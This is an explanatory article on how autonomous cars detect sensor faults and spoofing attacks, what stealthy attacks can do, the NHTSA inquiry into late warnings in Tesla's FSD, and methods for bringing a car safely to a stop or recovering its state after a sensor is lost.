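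In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) try to identify a fault without a spare sensor. They simulated a spacecraft that uses one camera to navigate around an asteroid, and considered three faults: a broken lens, a scene with too little visible detail, and a scene moving too fast across the image. Six tests measure things such as the number of recognisable points, the sharpness of the image and the number of points that don't move.

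Each fault leaves a different pattern in the results. A broken lens increases the number of points that stay still. Poor lighting reduces the number of recognisable points but leaves the motion tests almost normal. The software calculates how likely the observed results would be under each fault and updates the probability of each one. Suppose a broken lens and poor lighting are equally likely at first, and a result is four times as likely with a broken lens as with poor lighting. The odds in favour of a broken lens become 4 to 1 after one such result and 16 to 1 after a second, if the two results are independent.

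All the methods tested, including one with simple fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only one method identified mild faults in every case. It turned the spacecraft to get images that would better distinguish between the possible causes. A car has much less freedom to do this because it can't swing its cameras around in traffic to test them. The simulation also allowed only one fault at a time and covered faults the researchers had defined in advance, so it provides little evidence that these methods would identify an attack disguised as a harmless fault.

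### The dependability cage

A German team has tested two of the four kinds of check on a real car. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors that run alongside the perception software. The Function Monitor compares the object lists from several detection networks, and the Anomaly Monitor checks for scenes unlike those in the training data.

The Function Monitor compares only the objects in a "Safe Zone" around the car, which changes with speed, steering angle and braking distance. Comparing every object would cause constant alarms, since a lidar may detect things beyond the camera's view. Inside the zone, the networks' outputs for each object's type, distance and size must match within limits that come from a hazard analysis. In the full design, a majority vote excludes a network whose output differs from the others, and the car continues with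 the rest.

The team ran the tests in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. To test the Function Monitor, they put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar network detected no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

The test used only two networks, so there was no majority and the monitor could not have determined which was wrong. Neither was quite right, because there was a box but no truck. Stopping was a sensible response to that uncertainty at car-park speed, but would carry risks on a motorway. The car also took its speed and steering angle from a satellite receiver, so false satellite signals might change the size or shape of the zone the monitor checks.

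In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data had included no pedestrians in that position, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop. After the team retrained the network with the recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian and the alarm no longer sounded. This shows that the car can collect useful training data, but not that the network had learned to recognise people lying down in other places, because the second test repeated the scene from the first.

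In this design, when the Anomaly Monitor raises an alarm, the car switches to simpler software that groups lidar points and matches them to basic shapes, such as a box for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. This could help when a neural network encounters something new, but it would help less against a laser attack, because the simpler software uses lidar too. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch, and they report no detection delays or false-alarm rates.

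### Adjusting the threshold to the time left for recovery

A fixed threshold ignores how close the car is to danger. Xu and colleagues designed a detector that changes its own threshold as the car moves. It keeps the threshold as high as possible, to limit false alarms, but low enough that the car could still recover after an alarm. At each step, it does the following:

1. It estimates the possible true states. The software takes the predicted state and adds a margin wide enough to include every state the car could really be in. The absence of an alarm limits this margin, because the residuals must have stayed below the threshold. The margin still grows with every step, so a slower calculation regularly finds a tighter range for a recent moment, using the search for the smallest set of false sensors.
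2. It checks whether recovery will remain possible. For each of the next K steps, it computes the safety deadline and looks for a sequence of commands that would bring the car from any of its possible states to a target region by then, without leaving the safe region.
3. It adjusts the threshold. If recovery isn't certain for all K steps, the threshold goes down. If there is time to spare, it goes up.
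4. It compares the window sum with the new threshold and raises the alarm if the sum is higher.

A lower threshold makes an alarm come sooner and, if no alarm comes, rules out more of the possible errors. In the lane example, the car can move 0.85 metres from the centre before it touches the line, and it needs about 0.2 metres to stop drifting after an alarm. If the predicted position is 0.3 metres off-centre and could be wrong by another 0.3 metres, the car would get no further than 0.8 metres from the centre, so recovery is certain. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.4 metres, the car might reach 0.9 metres, so the threshold has to come down until the possible error is no more than 0.35 metres.

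Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a four-vehicle platoon, a car keeping its lane and an aircraft controlling its pitch. They used three kinds of false data (shifted, delayed and replayed readings), with 100 runs for each combination, and set K to three steps of 40 milliseconds. They counted an alarm as late if, just before it sounded, recovery was no longer certain for the next three steps. The table shows the range across the three kinds of false data for the two road-vehicle simulations.

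| Simulation | Detector | False-alarm rate | Late alarms per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Adjustable threshold | 1.2–1.3% | 0 |
| Platoon | Fixed window sum | 4.8–7.2% | 59–82 |
| Platoon | CUSUM | 2.6–4.4% | 37–77 |
| Lane keeping | Adjustable threshold | 6.8–8.3% | 0 |
| Lane keeping | Fixed window sum | 12.6–17.2% | 72–80 |
| Lane keeping | CUSUM | 8.6–16.1% | 54–63 |

The new detector did better on both measures in these two simulations. In the aircraft simulation, it again had no late alarms, but with shifted and delayed readings it gave more false alarms than either of the other detectors.

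The new detector's zero late alarms are less surprising than they look, because the test measures the same condition that the detector is designed to maintain, and the other two detectors had no information about that condition. A late alarm means only that recovery was no longer guaranteed, so the 59 to 82 late alarms in the platoon should not all be counted as crashes.

The false-alarm rates are a bigger obstacle to using the method in a car. The paper doesn't specify what they are percentages of, but a rate such as 7.3% can't be a share of 100 runs, so they are probably shares of individual checks. At 25 checks a second, a rate of about 7% would mean nearly two false alarms every second. Each would switch the car from its normal controller to a recovery controller that drives less well.

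In the platoon simulation, doubling the maximum noise raised the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 18.1%. The rate reached 53.1% when the vehicles also had to return to a narrower range of distances. Both changes make recovery uncertain sooner, so the detector must lower its threshold to a level that ordinary errors can exceed.

The team also drove a small four-wheeled robot around a circular track at 0.3 metres per second, about 1 km/h, and falsified its inertial readings. The new detector raised the alarm early enough for the robot to return to the middle of the track. With a fixed threshold, the alarm sounded while the robot was still on the track, but the robot then left the track and hit an obstacle. The test shows that a correct alarm can come too late, although it was a single comparison at very low speed.

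All the calculations fit within each 40-millisecond step except the slower one, which runs in parallel. The guarantee requires a linear model, a known limit on the noise and sensors that measure the complete state. Those conditions are reasonable for a car's position in its lane. Neither the guarantee nor the safety deadline covers a pedestrian whom an attack has removed from the data.

### Attacks that never trigger the alarm

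An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. Griffioen and colleagues calculated how much harm such an attack can do and how long a system can withstand it. They assume an attacker much more powerful than someone with a laser at the roadside. This attacker can alter every command to the machine and every measurement from it, and may know exactly how the machine works.

With that much control, an attack can be perfectly stealthy. Suppose the attacker adds a steering command that moves the car half a metre to the right, and subtracts the same distance from every measurement. The readings are the same as they would be without an attack, so no threshold on the residual can reveal it. The attacker is still limited by how fast the steering can physically move the car sideways.

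Griffioen and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the chance of an alarm at each check stays at or below a chosen value. This limits how far a stealthy attack can shift the residuals. In the chi-squared test, the chance of an alarm depends on the sum of the squared biases in the window, with each bias divided by the normal spread before squaring, so limiting the chance also limits the sum. In the single-reading version of the lane example, with a threshold of 0.6 metres, an attacker who accepts about a 2% chance of an alarm at each check can shift the residual by 0.2 metres. Raising the threshold to 0.8 metres doubles the possible shift to 0.4 metres.

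The method turns these limits into a safe time by drawing a region around the normal state that must contain the system. Each attacked step can enlarge the region by one factor, and each normal step shrinks it by another. Suppose an attacked step multiplies the region's size by 1.2, a normal step multiplies it by 0.9, and the system is safe as long as the size stays below 2. Starting from 1, the size reaches 1.73 after three attacked steps and 2.07 after four, so the system can withstand three in a row. After those three, the region needs about five normal steps to shrink back to its original size. A second region contains the effect of random noise with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

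The bound is conservative because the region may include states that no real attack could reach. A system may stay safe for longer than the bound, but until then, its probability of being safe is at least the chosen value. As with the repeated attacks described earlier, something must interrupt the attack now and then, for example by restarting the control software from a clean copy.

Griffioen and colleagues applied the method to four connected water tanks, which become unsafe if they overflow. The bound guaranteed safety with 99% probability if the tanks were free of attack for two steps in every four, with each step lasting two seconds. With only two attack-free steps in every ten, it gave no guarantee. In 1,000 simulated runs with the longest attacks the bound allowed, no tank overflowed.

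The tank results don't provide a time limit for cars, because water levels change slowly and fit a linear model well. The bound also assumes an attacker who controls everything, which makes it pessimistic for a car with one false sensor. But it is too optimistic in that it covers only stealthy attacks. The researchers leave for later work any stronger attack that the detector notices only after a delay.

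A car can make stealthy attacks harder by actively testing its sensors. In one method, called physical watermarking, the car adds small random changes to its control commands and checks whether the sensors show the resulting movements. A replayed recording would fail this check because it would show movements from an earlier moment. The method works only while the random sequence stays secret, and the movements would have to be large enough to measure but too small to bother passengers.

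### Late warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving

An investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) provides rare evidence of late detection on public roads, although it concerns natural conditions rather than attacks, and supervised driving rather than driverless cars. It examines Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras. FSD's degradation detection system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

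NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. In one of them, a Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, also lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

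In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning at that point comes too late to help the driver. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 69 metres before braking, and a firm stop takes another 64 metres. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver would need the warning nearly 5 seconds before the car would otherwise reach it.

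Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also believes there may have been more crashes than Tesla reported, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

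Tesla has been more confident in public. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare, according to the document in which NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation. Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sun by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". If drivers believe that, they have less reason to watch for the conditions in which the warnings have come too late.

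In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA told Tesla to provide how long the software takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it first comes into view, and how long until the driver gets an alert. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked, too, about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which bears on the dispute over relying on cameras alone.

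In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real problems. The agency closed a separate investigation into needless braking, covering 695,000 Teslas, on the same day because it had found little demonstrated hazard, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

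Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way. Outsiders can see little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

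NHTSA can't tell from nine crashes how often the detection system fails, because there is no crash report when a warning comes in time to prevent the crash. It would need to know how often FSD drove into glare, fog or dust, how often it warned the driver, and how many seconds the driver then had.

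## Bringing the car to safety after a sensor is lost

An alarm stops the car from acting on bad data, but the car still has to reach safety with the sensors it has left. If it has lost one of several cameras, it may be able to finish the trip, but with no view of the road it can do little more than brake along the path it last planned.

### Six possible responses

The table lists the responses roughly in order of how much sensing they need. Handing over control comes last because it depends on a person. The times and distances are illustrative, for a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

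| Response | What it needs | Time and road used | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on in degraded mode | Other sensors that cover everything the route demands | No fixed limit | Another sensor fails, or bad weather weakens the remaining ones |
| Slow down | A trustworthy view at least as long as the stopping distance | About 3 s and 50 m to halve the speed gently | Much faster traffic comes up from behind |
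| Leave the road | A view to the side and rear, an accurate position and a free place to stop | Often tens of seconds and several hundred metres | The car crosses a lane it can't see, or somebody is in the stopping place |
| Stop in lane | The car's position in the lane and a view ahead | 5 s and 50 m at 4 m/s² | Drivers behind don't expect a stationary car |
| Stop without outside sensing | Motion sensors and a stored path | 4 s and 40 m at 5 m/s² | The road bends, the speed is high, or anyone enters the path |
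| Hand over to a person | Somebody ready to drive, and enough sensing until they do | 10 s and 200 m | Nobody responds, or the remaining sensing fails first |

### Driving on or stopping at once

In degraded mode, a car keeps driving with reduced speed, range or functions. Waymo's car with the blocked camera did this when it drove itself back to its depot. To plan for this, a manufacturer has to fit enough sensors for the car to keep driving after any one type fails. If the car only has to stop, it needs fewer sensors.

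In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) worked out how much this choice changes the hardware. Their model car has eight sensors, two computers, two data networks, two power supplies and four steering and braking units. They scored how well it could perform 16 functions in conditions such as rain and fog, relative to the same car with no faults. After a fault, the car had to keep 70% of its normal perception to continue driving, but only 50% to stop safely.

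Under the original plan, the car continued driving after losing all its cameras, all its lidars or all its radars. It passed the test for the car as a whole but failed in six cases when the researchers checked each direction separately. The worst case was measuring the relative speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars failed. In the model, radar is the best sensor for that job, and fog weakens cameras and lidar far more than radar.

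The researchers then tried all 32 ways of assigning five types of sensor fault to either continued driving or an immediate stop. The same hardware passed under the four plans in which the car stopped after losing the cameras, the lidars or the radars, whether or not it also stopped for dirt or misalignment. Stopping also made individual sensors less critical. Removing one sensor at a time caused 292 additional failures in the directional test under the original plan, but only 73 when all five faults led to a stop. The rear camera was still the only part the car could do without, and only under two of the four plans.

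The study shows that nobody can judge whether a car has enough sensors without knowing what it is supposed to do after a fault. All the inputs are invented, including the 70% and 50% thresholds, so the study doesn't show that any real car could lose its rear camera. The best redesign cut lifetime costs by about 5.5%, but that figure leaves out the costs of interrupted trips, towing and idle cars, which rise when a car stops more often. The real saving would therefore be smaller and might disappear.

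### Matching speed to the remaining view

When a car can't see an area, it can assume that somebody might be there. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* as a switch between a "clear" and a "blocked" mode. The car moves the same way in both modes, but fewer states count as safe in the blocked mode.

For a hidden stationary obstacle, the car must be able to stop within the distance it can still see reliably. Solving the earlier stopping formula for speed gives

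v = a × (√(r² + 2d/a) − r)

where d is the length of the trustworthy view, a is the deceleration and r is the delay before full braking. The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds.

| Trustworthy view | Maximum speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Maximum speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 101 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h |

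The car has to reach the lower speed before the shorter view becomes a problem. If its view suddenly shrinks from 80 to 40 metres while it is doing 100 km/h, it is already going too fast for the distance it can see. It can still use what it saw just before the loss, but that information soon goes out of date.

Moving road users require lower speeds. On a narrow lane with a 40-metre view, the car must leave half of that distance for an oncoming car to stop, which lowers its maximum safe speed from 69 to 46 km/h, provided the other driver is equally careful. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van can require a much lower speed. If the pedestrian starts 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path and walks at 2 metres per second, they reach the path in 0.75 seconds. To be sure of either stopping or getting past first, the car would have to drive at no more than about 11 km/h.

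Few people would accept a taxi that passed every parked van at that speed. The general formulation by Zheng and colleagues therefore lets the designer permit a small probability of breaking the safety condition. A lost sensor makes this probability harder to choose, because the blind area it leaves travels with the car, while a parked van hides part of the road for only a second or two.

A planner can be cautious without slowing the car as much if it prepares two plans that share the same first few metres. Approaching a blind corner, the car slows just enough that it could still stop, and waits until it can see round the corner to decide whether to stop or drive on. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers increasingly use such plans for uncertain traffic, but mostly handle internal faults by switching to a fallback after a monitor detects the fault. If a sensor is lost, the car may therefore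 be driving too fast for its fallback when the monitor detects the loss.

### Leaving the road or stopping in lane

Stopping in lane needs the least manoeuvring of any response that still uses a view of the road, but it leaves the car as an obstacle in traffic. Safe-D's *Autonomous Emergency Navigation to a Safe Roadside Location* (2020), a US university research project, aimed to replace this kind of stop, which its researchers described as a hazard to the car and other vehicles. Their car has to use lidar and a stereo camera to find a safe place outside the lane, plan a path there, and steer and brake along it. This is therefore a good response to the loss of a side radar, but not to the loss of the lidar. The researchers tested it only in simulation.

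The manoeuvre also has a time limit if the car can no longer see behind it. Suppose the next lane was empty for 40 metres behind the car when the sensor failed, and other traffic travels at most 10 metres per second faster. Another car could be alongside after 4 seconds. A lane change can take about that long, so the car has to start almost at once or stay in its lane.

Pulling over can be worse than staying still when the car has misunderstood what happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, because its software had not recognised that she was underneath. No sensor had broken, but a car with a damaged sensor could make the same mistake.

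Stopping in lane is easiest to justify at low speed on a quiet street. On a motorway, in a tunnel or on a level crossing, driving slowly for a few hundred metres may be much safer, if the car still has the sensors to do it.

### Stopping without outside sensing

If a power failure cuts off all the cameras, lidars, radars and satellite positioning at once, the car can follow the last path it stored and estimate its progress from its own motion. *Inertial Navigation and Position Uncertainty during a Blind Safe Stop* (Jonasson, Rogenfelt and colleagues, 2020) measures how accurate that estimate is. The estimate uses an inertial measurement unit, four wheel-speed sensors and a sensor on the pinion, a small gear in the steering system. The design assumes that these sensors keep working on their own power supply.

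In one trial, the position estimated from wheel speeds alone drifted unacceptably far, partly because tyres slip and their exact radius is uncertain. The inertial sensors measured turning more accurately. To limit the effect of slip, the software used the speed of the faster wheel on each axle, since a braking wheel may lock but won't turn faster than the car is moving.

The team recorded a Volvo XC90 braking at about 5 metres per second squared on asphalt with good grip. The tests covered straight driving, slopes, a lane change and a bend. The errors grew markedly when the car began braking at more than 70 km/h. In the bend at 120 km/h, the sideways error was large compared with the width of a motorway lane, which the researchers considered dangerous. A more complex filter that modelled the steering reduced the sideways error by 15%, which was not enough to solve the problem. The car's ordinary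 satellite receiver did worse than the motion sensors, so adding it back would not have helped much.

A faster car travels further before it stops, so a small error in heading takes it further off course. At this braking rate, the car needs 38 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 111 metres from 120 km/h. If its estimated heading is wrong by one degree throughout, it ends up 0.7 metres to one side when stopping from 70 km/h and 1.9 metres when stopping from 120 km/h.

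A person steered through the bend, and the researchers ran their filters on the recorded data. The results therefore show how accurately the car could estimate its position, but not how well it could steer itself to a stop. They also slightly overstate that accuracy, because the Volvo's own unit had no sensor for pitch (nose-up and nose-down rotation), so the team took that measurement from its far more accurate reference instrument.

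The car can prepare for a blind stop by limiting its speed beforehand. The patent application *Vehicle Safe Stop* (Jonasson and Broström, 2018) describes a controller that calculates the maximum speed at which the car could make a blind stop and stay close enough to its intended path. According to the European Patent Office abstract, the controller predicts the path ahead while the sensors still work, looks up how far the car may deviate there, and derives a speed limit or braking rate. With a one-degree error, a car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side could travel at up to 79 km/h, but only 46 km/h with 0.29 metres to spare.

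The brakes and steering also need instructions if the main computer fails. *Safety Stoppage Device and Autonomous Road Vehicle Equipped Therewith* (European Patent Office, 2021) describes brake and steering units that check the computer's commands for faults. If they find one, they carry out a separately stored stopping manoeuvre. Waymo's safety reports describe a similar safeguard, a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the car to a stop. These designs deal with a dead or faulty computer, but they don't help if a working computer sends reasonable-looking commands based on false sensor data.

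### Handing over to a person

Under UN Regulation 157, if a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It slows down, normally in its own lane, and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

The original regulation limited such systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment allows up to 130 km/h. In 10 seconds, a car covers 167 metres at the lower speed and 361 metres at the higher one. The system has to drive safely over that whole distance, so a handover needs more working sensors than an immediate stop.

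California law similarly requires an automated car to be able to stop completely if nobody takes control after a failure. Neither rule guarantees that the car will stop in a good place or that it will notice the failure. False but plausible data can keep it from noticing.

### Working out where the car is after an attack

Recovery methods try to undo the effects of an attack while the car is still moving. When the alarm sounds, the car may be out of position and may have a false estimate of where it is. Starting from a checkpoint, a saved record of the car's trusted position and motion, the methods first rebuild an estimate of the car's current state and find the safety deadline, as described earlier. If the detector can tell which sensors are wrong, some methods keep using the others. The methods then calculate commands that, before the deadline, bring the car into a target set, a range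 of acceptable final states, without passing through an unsafe state. For parking on the shoulder, the target set consists of states in which the car is stopped within a given strip of road.

The checkpoint has to be older than the longest plausible detection delay. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* shows that saving checkpoints more often reduces the error, because the model has a shorter period to reconstruct, but uses more memory. In a simulated wheeled robot with false position and wheel data, the reconstruction stayed much closer to the truth than the estimate from a standard filter that kept using the false readings. Once the error could exceed the permitted maximum, the robot would have to stop or switch to a simpler mode. For a car, the paper suggests driving at a safe speed to the nearest repair centre.

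### How the error grows while the car ignores a sensor

Some errors grow faster as time passes. Suppose the car's turn-rate sensor has a constant error of 0.1 degrees per second and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. The heading error grows steadily, so the car moves further off course each second than it did the second before. The sideways error is proportional to the square of the time: 0.07 metres after 2 seconds, 0.4 metres after 5 and 1.7 metres after 10.

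In the earlier lane example, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side, a car with only its motion sensors left would cross the line after 7 seconds, so it couldn't wait 10 seconds for a driver to take over.

A slow, stealthy attack makes this worse because the checkpoint has to be older. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) found that false satellite positions could stay undetected for 15 to 18 seconds on drones and ground robots, so the vehicles had to keep at least that much history. With the turn-rate error above, 15 seconds of reconstruction would put a car 3.9 metres off, which is more than the width of a lane. A working lidar or camera can prevent this by correcting the estimate along the way, so it matters a great deal whether the detector can identify the healthy sensors.

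### Linear, nonlinear and probabilistic recovery

Overlapping teams developed several of the main methods, each improving on the last. The 2020 method by Zhang, Chen and colleagues uses the linear model and deadline calculation described earlier. It recovered the system in all 15 simulated tests, which covered five systems and three kinds of false data. However, it is not guaranteed to find a suitable series of commands, and the system's path back to the target could swing widely.

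In *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021) made the return smoother by penalising large deviations and abrupt commands. Their method also keeps the system in the target set for a while afterwards, so it doesn't drift out again before someone can reset the sensor.

*Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed linear model with a known nonlinear one and computed a new linear approximation as the system moved. The method kept using healthy sensors and checked each planned recovery before carrying it out. In simulations of a chemical reactor, a drone and a ship, it brought the system closest to the intended state. In the reactor, an older method recovered in time after a detection delay of half a second but not after one second,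 while the new one still succeeded at 1.4 seconds. The team didn't test a car or report success rates.

All these methods need a firm limit on random errors, which can make the deadline too early to meet. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, in *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), instead look for the commands most likely to bring the car to its target, and their method always returns an answer. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide has to stop on a shoulder 2.5 metres wide, so its centre can be at most 0.3 metres from the middle of the shoulder. The best plan succeeds 68% of the time if the final sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and 95% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.15 metres. Guaranteed recovery may be impossible in both cases, but a 95% chance is far better than continuing to steer by the false data.

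Their tests are the most relevant to cars. In a driving simulator, false inertial readings steered a car into the oncoming lane. The alarm came after 1.5 seconds, and the car then had to reach the shoulder. The team ran similar tests with a small robot car and with a simulated drone that had to return to its height. The table shows how often the vehicle ended in the target set under each method.

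| Method | Simulated car | Robot car | Simulated drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replaces the false readings, normal controller continues | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2021 linear-quadratic method | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Probabilistic method, all sensors ignored | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Probabilistic method, healthy sensors kept | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 2021 method found no solution for the robot car, so the attack continued to control it. The simplest method wrongly estimated that the robot was on the shoulder, so the robot stopped in the middle of the lane.

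The robot took about 3 seconds to complete the probabilistic method. Including the detection delay, it spent 4.5 seconds either acting on false data or recovering, which is a long time in an oncoming lane. A run counted as a success if the vehicle ended in the right strip, so this measure doesn't show whether it would have hit anybody on the way.

### Finding out which sensors to keep

Dash and colleagues used a system called DeLorean to identify the attacked sensors before recovery. It tracks errors over several time steps to work out which sensor could have caused them. In simulation, it identified the right sensors in 95% of cases on average, compared with 56% to 63% for methods that only checked the latest readings against a threshold.

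An example with a drone shows the benefit. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres, and the attack affected two of its five types of sensor. The older linear-quadratic method ignored all five. Without feedback, it wrongly estimated that the drone was still too low and sent it up to 18 metres.

The next table shows the share of missions that succeeded with a simulated drone and a simulated ground robot. A mission succeeded if the vehicle didn't crash or stall and finished within 10 metres of its destination.

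| Types of sensor attacked | Software replacement for sensors | Learned controller | Linear-quadratic, all sensors ignored | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

The learned controller, called PID-Piper, worked perfectly when one type of sensor gave false readings, but its performance collapsed with two because its model's errors became too large once several inputs were wrong. DeLorean's advantage shrank as fewer reliable sensors remained, and it did no better than the method it builds on when all five types were under attack.

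These rates don't transfer to cars. Dash and colleagues added false values in software instead of attacking real sensors. An error of 10 metres is also nearly three lane widths. They tested only sensors that measure the vehicle's own motion, such as satellite receivers and gyroscopes, not cameras or lidar that detect other road users.

### Why recovery doesn't reveal a new pedestrian

A recovery method reconstructs the car's own position and motion from its recorded commands, which contain no information about obstacles, such as a child who has just run into the road. Dash and colleagues assume that there are no obstacles in the vehicle's way, and note that most earlier work does the same. They leave obstacles to a separate avoidance system, but on a driverless car that system may depend on the sensor that the recovery method has excluded.

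The car can use what it saw before the loss for a short time. From 60 km/h, a car braking blind at 5 metres per second squared takes 3.3 seconds to stop, in which someone moving at 2 metres per second can cover 6.7 metres. The stop is safe for pedestrians only if the last trustworthy view showed nobody within that distance of the car's path. From 30 km/h, the stop takes half as long and the clear space needs to be only 3.3 metres on each side, but many city pavements are closer than that.

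A removal attack takes away even this protection, because the last view may also be false. The car has to rely on what it saw before the attack, and anyone nearby has had longer to move since then. If the alarm comes 1.5 seconds after the attack began, the clear space needed at 60 km/h grows from 6.7 to 9.7 metres. Unless some sensor still covers the road ahead, the car should therefore brake as well as steer back to the correct lane position.

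### When stopping is what the attacker wants

If a car stops whenever it detects an attack, anyone who can trigger the detector can stop the car. Dash and colleagues raise this objection about drones, which may come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands if they land automatically. Passengers in a stopped robotaxi may be unable to get away, and several stopped cars can block a street or delay an ambulance. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised robotaxis without a sensor attack, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

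In a single incident on a quiet street, an unwanted stop usually does less harm than driving on with false data. This is less clear on a motorway, or if the attack is easy to repeat. Interference made one lidar shut itself down until somebody restarted it, so a short attack could leave a car stranded for much longer than the attack lasted.

Requiring a second check before recovery reduces the number of unnecessary recoveries. In simulated flights with a moderate wind and no attack, DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in 5% of runs, compared with 15% to 20% for the threshold methods. Recovery should also be safe when nothing is wrong. When Zhang, Burbano and colleagues started their recovery method after false alarms, the drone always returned to the right height, and the simpler linear systems reached their targets in 97% of cases. However, a car near its safety deadline may not have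 time for a second check.

The most useful response to an attack is to let the car drive slowly out of range, if its remaining sensors allow it. Dash and colleagues assume that an attack can reach up to 200 metres. At 20 km/h, a car would cover that distance in 36 seconds and could then stop somewhere safer. This works against roadside equipment but not against a vehicle that follows the car, and it requires the hardware for degraded driving. A manufacturer that fits fewer sensors because it plans for the car to stop after every serious fault gives up this escape. The architecture study by Ferreira and Fallahi covers only faults, so its comparison leaves out this disadvantage.
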